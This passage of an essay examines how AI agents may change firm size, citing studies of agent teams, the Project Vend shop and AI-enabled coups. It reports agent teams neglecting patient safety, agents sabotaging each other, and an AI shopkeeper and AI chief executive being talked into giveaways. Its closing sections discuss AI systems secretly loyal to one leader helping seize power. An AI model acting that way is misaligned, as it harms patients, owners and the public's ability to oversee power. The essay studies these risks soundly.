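Headquarters must still make believable promises to people whose effort it needs. In 2010 Google offered certain units the freedom to run like independent start-ups, needing almost no approvals from headquarters, while it handled their legal work, offices and travel. Klein notes that insiders doubted this freedom would last. He quotes a TechCrunch reporter who had seen many founders accept such assurances when they sold their companies, only to have the buyer gradually impose its procedures.

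Customers may be sceptical too. Klein (2006), in *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*, describes how Molson Coors, then North America's third-largest brewer, hid that it made Blue Moon, a beer for people who like small breweries. Klein concludes that buyers do not believe a large parent will leave a small subsidiary alone. They may instead just dislike large companies, but either way, replacing the brewer's managers with AI would not win them over.

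Suppliers and software developers have a more serious worry. A developer who builds a product on a large firm's platform has to trust the firm not to copy it once it succeeds, and AI makes copying cheaper. A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to give such assurances. OpenAI had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, while the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had unpublished results on a related problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that nobody saw the mathematicians' work or accessed their data. The company cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use such tools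 for unpublished discoveries. Those who decide they cannot will keep their best work away from the firm, much as Williamson's division manager does not make a saving that headquarters might take.

AI weakens this limit as it replaces the people concerned. A firm that can copy an excellent AI engineer has less need to buy a start-up for its founders. It could also offer outsiders the same safeguards it gives its own managers, such as rules they can inspect. The limit still matters wherever people contribute something valuable that the firm cannot produce itself.

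### Teams of AI agents

Even agents with the same aims can neglect a job that belongs to nobody. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, running on the same model. Each had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average costs to $1,000 a patient, which was impossible because catching that many would cost at least $1,445.

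A more capable model does not reliably make a safer team. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and at most 5 for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models.

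Team members tested the whole program less often than a single agent did, and when they noticed that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of it on the recommender. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one coder in charge of the safety of the whole program, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the project manager write out the safety requirements first.

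Because the two goals conflict, the teams' programs that missed more patients also cost less, and an owner who cared only about cost might have preferred them. But the teams balanced the goals differently from the same model working alone. This resembles Williamson's control loss among workers who have no aims of their own.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that act for different people and have to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for two Claude models. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs altogether. The other figures are percentages of the best achievable result.

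| Shared resource | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Queue for adding code before a release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

Larger teams left a larger share of their agents idle. In the computing task, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents did something in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. Teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator once they were given a leader instructed to rank jobs by value, but teams of sixteen still did not. Clearer instructions raised the clinic teams to 95.3% and 91.8%, also above the coordinator. In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, adding a leader made almost no difference. Stopping agents from completing an order before they had read their messages helped much more.

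A team in which each agent serves a different user resembles a group of separate firms more than a single firm, and the coordinator acts as headquarters. The comparison partly supports the case for larger firms, because central control used shared resources better. But apart from the clinic, the largest group in these three tasks had sixteen users, and much of the coordinator's advantage disappeared once the separate agents had good rules.

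### More agents and central control

Central control does not help with every kind of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, with equal computing budgets. Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where members could research different questions at once. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

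Coordinators also helped keep mistakes from spreading. By one estimate, based on the extra work that coordination failures cause, agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and centrally coordinated teams by a factor of 4.4. The effect on results was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The models tested were from 2025.

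Some evidence suggests that the cost of organising rises with size, as Coase expected. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that AI agents building applications used the fewest tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per agent in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. The paper measures tokens per agent, not per finished product, so it does not show that eight is the most productive size.

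Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice when they should divide the work. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of a project the same name. In another, agents competing for a limited system sent it 2.4 million job requests, of which it accepted 117. Giving each agent a different number sometimes helps. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. With the model Sol, they completed 7.25 on average when each agent received a different number and 5.12 when all nine received the same one. With another model, Haiku, the numbers made no difference.

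Patel's central AI depends on agents pooling what they know, and most current models do this badly. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, and divided the facts so that the ones all four agents had favoured the wrong option. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on other models. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. But these agents communicated in words, and Patel expects future ones to share knowledge more directly.

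Developers may train these weaknesses away. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that elaborate instructions for teams of agents will soon be unnecessary, just as models no longer need a reminder to think step by step. It also predicts that most economically important tasks will divide into parts that need little shared context. Some progress is already visible. When Anthropic gave three agents conflicting orders about the same program, agents running on older models sabotaged each other, and most of their conflicts ended by force or were never resolved. With Mythos 5, 98% of conflicts ended in a truce.

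### A shop with an AI chief executive

Project Vend tested AI management in a tiny real business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, first had a single Claude agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent lost money and sold goods below cost when staff talked it into it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set targets for the shopkeeper and had to approve financial decisions.

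Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash, the chief executive, approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. The shop began to make money, perhaps despite Cash's decisions. Anthropic gives more credit to better research tools and to a procedure that made the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A separate agent that made branded merchandise also did well.

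Cash and the shopkeeper ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, including a tendency to please customers, so Cash added little judgement that the shopkeeper lacked. The pair fared worse with the Wall Street Journal's staff, who were trying to exploit them. According to a reporter's account in To Vima, the shopkeeper gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5, and the journalists staged a boardroom coup against Cash. Much more capable models have appeared since, so these failures are weak evidence of what an AI manager could do now. Supervising an agent with a copy of itself may remain difficult for longer.

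### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations is the strongest evidence that AI agents can coordinate in large numbers. Eighty-eight hours after the first agents began, a group of about 10,000 proved that the equations can break down and produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. OpenAI reports that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on the problem and produced about 130 billion tokens. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to about $6.5 million.

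OpenAI's staff did some of the work of a headquarters. They gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. After agents solved a related problem, the staff moved other agents off less promising problems and showed them the solution. The staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

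The problem also suited a large team. One correct proof was enough, so failed attempts wasted only computing time, and groups did not have to make their work fit together. Anyone can check a proof without trusting its author. GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to put this one into Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. That work came after the 88 hours, so the agents did not need a complete formal check to coordinate. They did need to recognise progress, which is easier when each step of an argument is either valid or not.

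Anthropic also found that results depended on the kind of work. A team of 45 agents found 266 security flaws in software, and another agent could judge whether each was real and new. Teams of 10 to 80 agents built a fantasy game, where the parts had to fit together and quality was a matter of taste. The results were poor whether or not one agent acted as chief executive.

Some business decisions resemble the search for flaws because a firm can quickly test the result, such as whether a program runs or a new delivery route saves fuel. But a firm may wait years to learn whether it should have entered a market or bought a rival, and even then it cannot be sure how the alternative would have turned out. It also cannot try ten thousand strategies and keep only the best. Training agents to work together on these slower decisions would require an earlier score, such as quarterly profit. The o3 results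 suggest that the agents might learn to cooperate in raising that score.

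## Whether firms will grow or shrink, and what follows for economic and political power

Firms might shrink even if AI managers are loyal and well informed. AI agents can lower both the cost of organising work inside a firm and the cost of buying it from others. Under Coase's rule, work will move out of firms if the cost of buying falls more than the cost of organising.

### The case for smaller firms

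Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could greatly reduce transaction costs. An agent looking for a component could request quotes from five hundred suppliers, where a human buyer might ask five, and bargain with many of them at once for months, because its time costs almost nothing. They expect large changes in what firms make and what they buy, but do not claim that firms will generally get smaller. They also warn that easy contact can congest a market, as when employers have to sort through a flood of AI-written job applications.

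In *The Headless Firm* (2026), Tassilo Klein and Sebastian Wieczorek predict smaller firms, at least in some industries. They founded Mantix, which builds software for the kind of firm they describe. They start from the cost of making many suppliers' systems work together. If every system needs its own link to every other, ten suppliers need 45 links and a hundred need 4,950. If each supplier connects once to a shared standard, ten suppliers need 10 links and a hundred need 100.

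The buyer still has to check the work. In the model, checking a task that involves *k* suppliers costs

b·k^γ + d·q·k².

The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's work separately. It grows more slowly than the number of suppliers if γ is below 1, which happens when the buyer can reuse the same tests. The second is the cost of checking that the pieces fit together, where q measures how much they depend on each other, from 0 to 1. Suppose b and d are 1 and γ is 0.5. Going from 4 suppliers to 16 raises the total cost from 2 to 4 if q is zero, but from 6 to 68 if q is 0.25. A firm could therefore buy research or drafting from many specialists, but would keep closely linked work, such as settling payments, in one place.

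Having fewer links does not in itself favour small firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use nearly the same arithmetic to argue for central ownership, because a headquarters also replaces the links between every pair of units with one link from itself to each unit. A shared standard only gives separate firms an advantage that a large firm already had.

Klein and Wieczorek predict that firms will break up where knowledge goes out of date quickly, as in law, medicine and software, and grow where it is more stable, as in logistics and manufacturing. Their reason is that a specialist in tax law can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients, while a large firm has to keep up in every field it covers. This argument is weaker if one general AI model can be kept up to date in all these fields, because its developer pays for each update once and every copy benefits. Klein and Wieczorek also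 assume that γ is below 1, and they have not tested their prediction against data on firm sizes.

Responsibility may also keep work inside firms. In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) point out that somebody has to answer for an audit or a medical decision. An accounting firm can let an outside agent extract figures from documents, because mistakes are easy to find. It will keep the final review and signature if checking is expensive and no contract can pass the blame to the supplier.

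### What happened with the internet

Economists and consultants made similar forecasts about earlier technology. In 1987 Thomas Malone and two colleagues predicted that information technology would shift activity from firms to markets. In 1998 Larry Downes and Chunka Mui proposed a "Law of Diminishing Firms", under which firms shrink towards nothing as transaction costs approach zero. Coase was more cautious when asked about this in 2000. He guessed that the cost of using markets sometimes falls as fast as the cost of organising and sometimes does not. By then companies were installing software that connected their orders, production and invoices, which made large firms easier to run.

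The internet mostly failed to eliminate price differences between sellers, though many economists had expected it to. Shahidi and colleagues suggest two reasons. As people became more productive, their time became more valuable, so they were still reluctant to spend it searching. Better search also helps buyers find the product that suits them best, which can let its seller charge more. AI agents would remove the time constraint but could match buyers with products even more closely.

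Sales became more concentrated in the same period. In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied about 5,000 US firms and found that those investing more in information technology grew in sales, with smaller and less certain effects on headcount. Their statistical tests suggest that the technology caused the growth, and they think it did so by letting firms copy the routines of their best branch to all the others.

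Retail followed this pattern. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers began deciding what each store stocked. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. This history counts against the idea that cheaper communication always shrinks firms. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because they can negotiate with suppliers as well as pass on instructions.

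### Four measures of size

A firm can grow by one measure and shrink by another. Economists may measure its size by its employees, its sales, the industries it operates in or the assets it controls. When Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, WhatsApp had about 55 employees and more than 450 million monthly users. None of the four measures exactly matches Coase's theory, which concerns how many activities a firm organises itself. A carmaker that starts buying door panels instead of making them organises fewer activities, even if it sells just as many cars.

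Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. In a US Census Bureau survey reported by Bonney and colleagues (2026), 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the figure was 50% to 60%. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, found that larger firms were also ahead across 15 other advanced economies and that the mix of industries did not explain the gap.

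Large firms are more likely to adopt AI, but this does not show that AI made them large. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that, outside the technology sector, companies with deep AI use had about 20% more employees than those with minimal use. The researchers think this is mainly because large companies adopt early, since they can spread the fixed costs over more revenue. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that the top 5% of public companies by revenue in each industry were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, but that larger adopters used it less per employee.

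The link between AI and concentration has weakened. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, tracked the spread of AI through US industries by counting job advertisements that asked for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, the top public company's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more in industries where AI jobs grew one standard deviation faster. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference was close to zero.

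They explain this by the fixed cost of adopting AI. Large firms pay it first and gain market share, and smaller firms win some of it back once AI is cheap enough for them. In their model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. Since about 18% of US firms already do, they expect concentration to fall. But the margin is narrow, and the fitted model puts current adoption at 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak. The model also assumes a fixed number of firms that each make one product, so it cannot show whether AI would lead firms to merge or enter new industries.

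Evidence on new firms favours the view that AI makes firms smaller. *AI as “Co-founder”* (2025) compares areas of China before and after the release of ChatGPT. Areas with more AI expertise gained about 410,000 extra new firms over two years, or 6% of all new firms in the country. The number of new small firms rose while the number of new large ones fell, perhaps because founders could start with less money and fewer staff. Some of these firms may grow later, and others may be bought. The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds that large established firms often buy AI start-ups.

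Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how a firm can command vast assets without owning them. In November 2026 its filing for a stock-market listing disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). An amended filing raised the total to $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with some payments due as late as 2045. EconoTimes reported that $70.7 billion was due within a year of September 30, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic may be able to avoid some of the payments, because $213.8 billion of the original total is conditional or can be terminated, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

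This fits Williamson's view that firms can buy from outside when the equipment would also suit other customers, as data centres often do. But contracts this long differ greatly from everyday market purchases. Anthropic directs what the machines do, while their owners decide anything the contracts leave open. Counting only Anthropic's employees or the machines it owns would greatly understate the resources it directs.

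### Large firms without market power, and small firms without independence

A firm has market power if it can keep its prices well above its costs without losing too many customers to rivals. Being large is not enough. A company with 5% of sales in each of fifty industries would be enormous, but its customers could buy from its competitors. The only pharmacy in a remote town can charge high prices even if it is tiny.

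The think tank ITIF (2024), which opposes treating size itself as a problem, notes that the top 1% of US corporations have gained share since the 1960s while their profit rates have stayed about the same. It concludes that they have passed their productivity gains on to workers and customers. However, Firooz and colleagues found that markups, the gap between prices and production costs, rose more in industries where AI spread faster, both before and after 2019. Both findings can be true, because a firm that spends heavily on software may need a larger markup on each sale to earn the same overall profit.

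Small firms may have little independence. Klein and Wieczorek expect a few huge "orchestrators", AI services that take customers' requests and pass them to specialist suppliers. Suppose a thousand legal-research firms receive all their work through one orchestrator, and each earns $100 for a task that costs it $80. The orchestrator could charge them almost $20 a task before they would be better off closing. The market would look highly competitive, but nearly all the profit would go to the orchestrator. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that an open technical standard may not prevent this, because a supplier that can connect to the orchestrator still needs the orchestrator to recommend it.

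Competition between AI developers offers some protection. A 2026 OECD report describes falling prices and repeated changes in which company has the best model. It also finds that computing power, data and skills are concentrated, and that AI companies increasingly own several stages of production. A small firm that can switch between models may therefore still depend on whoever owns the chips those models run on.

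### From economic to political power

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways economic concentration could affect politics. Large firms can lobby more effectively, and research they cite finds that US policy follows the wishes of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. Firms whose AI systems answer questions and summarise the news can influence what voters know. If AI reduces the rewards for learning, people may invest less in education, and education tends to go with political participation and stable democracy. They treat this last effect as an open question.

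Only lobbying depends much on firm size. When a law would help a thousand small firms, each is tempted to let the others pay for the campaign, while a single large firm would keep the whole benefit and so has more reason to pay. But a company with few employees could run the AI assistant that most voters consult, and education could lose its value as easily in an economy of tiny automated firms as in one of very large firms.

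Headcount also matters because rulers and company heads have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, resign or warn outsiders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, that AI could remove this check. A small group might seize power if AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, especially if those systems were secretly loyal to one leader or if few other people had access to the most capable ones.

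AI loyal enough to solve Williamson's incentive problem would also free the person in charge from depending on other people. A company that replaced most of its staff with loyal AI would be smaller by headcount, but its chief executive would have more power over what it did.

### Rival states

Wei Dai and Rohin Shah disagreed about whether governments would prevent this kind of concentration. In the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai argued that countries limit the size of companies partly because monopolies and unwieldy management make an economy less efficient. If AI removed these inefficiencies, competition between countries would favor those that let companies merge, and eventually those that put their whole economy under one AI. Dai recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to outperform market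 economies, but he admitted that this was also a warning against predicting the future from theory.

Shah expected antitrust law to hold, since companies already want to merge and the law often stops them. Dai replied that the law seems to forbid only mergers that reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly, so it might not stop a merger between two monopolies in different industries, which do not compete. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would still apply, but wanted to ask a lawyer. He also thought voters' fear of concentrated power did more than foreign competition to restrain companies, and Dai accepted that this pressure would continue. Shah was less worried about a government gaining economic power if voters still controlled it, though they might lose that control if, for example, AI-made propaganda won every election.

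Shah also objected that countries do not disappear when their economies fall behind. Voters may replace a government that delivers slow growth, but politicians then compete to please voters rather than to be efficient. Dai answered that slower countries would lose bargaining power, and that leaders and voters also want military strength and prestige. They agreed that direct military competition would create real pressure. Shulman had earlier raised this possibility for copied human minds, suggesting that if economies doubled within weeks, one country might soon be able to disarm the rest.

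Whether a country would abandon antitrust law to keep up with a rival depends largely on how much faster the rival grew. If the country grew at 3% a year and its rival at 3.5%, it would fall only about 5% behind in a decade, which gives it little reason to change the law. If the rival's economy doubled every few weeks, the country might have to respond within months. Dai and Shah had no estimate of how much more productive one AI would be than many competing firms.

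### Remedies and objections

Competition policy is the most familiar remedy. Governments can block mergers, split companies up, or require them to let customers move their data and use rival services. Shahidi and colleagues favour guaranteed access to essential infrastructure, but warn that established firms may shape such rules to protect themselves, and that too much regulation could slow useful applications. ITIF objects that breaking up large firms would make them less efficient. Merger rules written for a single market are also poorly suited to a company that is very large overall but has only a modest presence in each industry.

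Firooz and colleagues propose helping more firms adopt AI. In their model, a subsidy of about 3% of adopters' revenue does the most good, because above that level the harm from higher markups outweighs the gain in productivity. But a subsidy tied to revenue would pay the most to large firms, which are also the most likely to use AI already.

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, suggests giving each person an AI agent to bargain for them. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, he imagines the agents of 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition and naming the price at which the residents would accept more pollution from a factory. This would help people who don't organise mainly because it takes too much effort, but it would help less against a government or company that can ignore the agreement afterwards. Krier acknowledges the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people with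 political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it. This is the problem Williamson saw with a firm's headquarters, on a larger scale. The agents might also come from the companies they were supposed to bargain with.

Other proposals would spread the gains or the decision-making more widely. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention public wealth funds, dividends for everyone and citizens' assemblies, without endorsing any of them. A dividend gives people income but no say in how AI is used, and the government can stop paying it. An assembly gives them a say only if those who control the AI have to follow its decisions.

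Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most capable ones among several institutions. These measures directly address the loss of human cooperation, since a system that refuses an illegal order does what a soldier or official might have done. However, whoever controls training can remove the refusals, so outsiders have to check every later version too.
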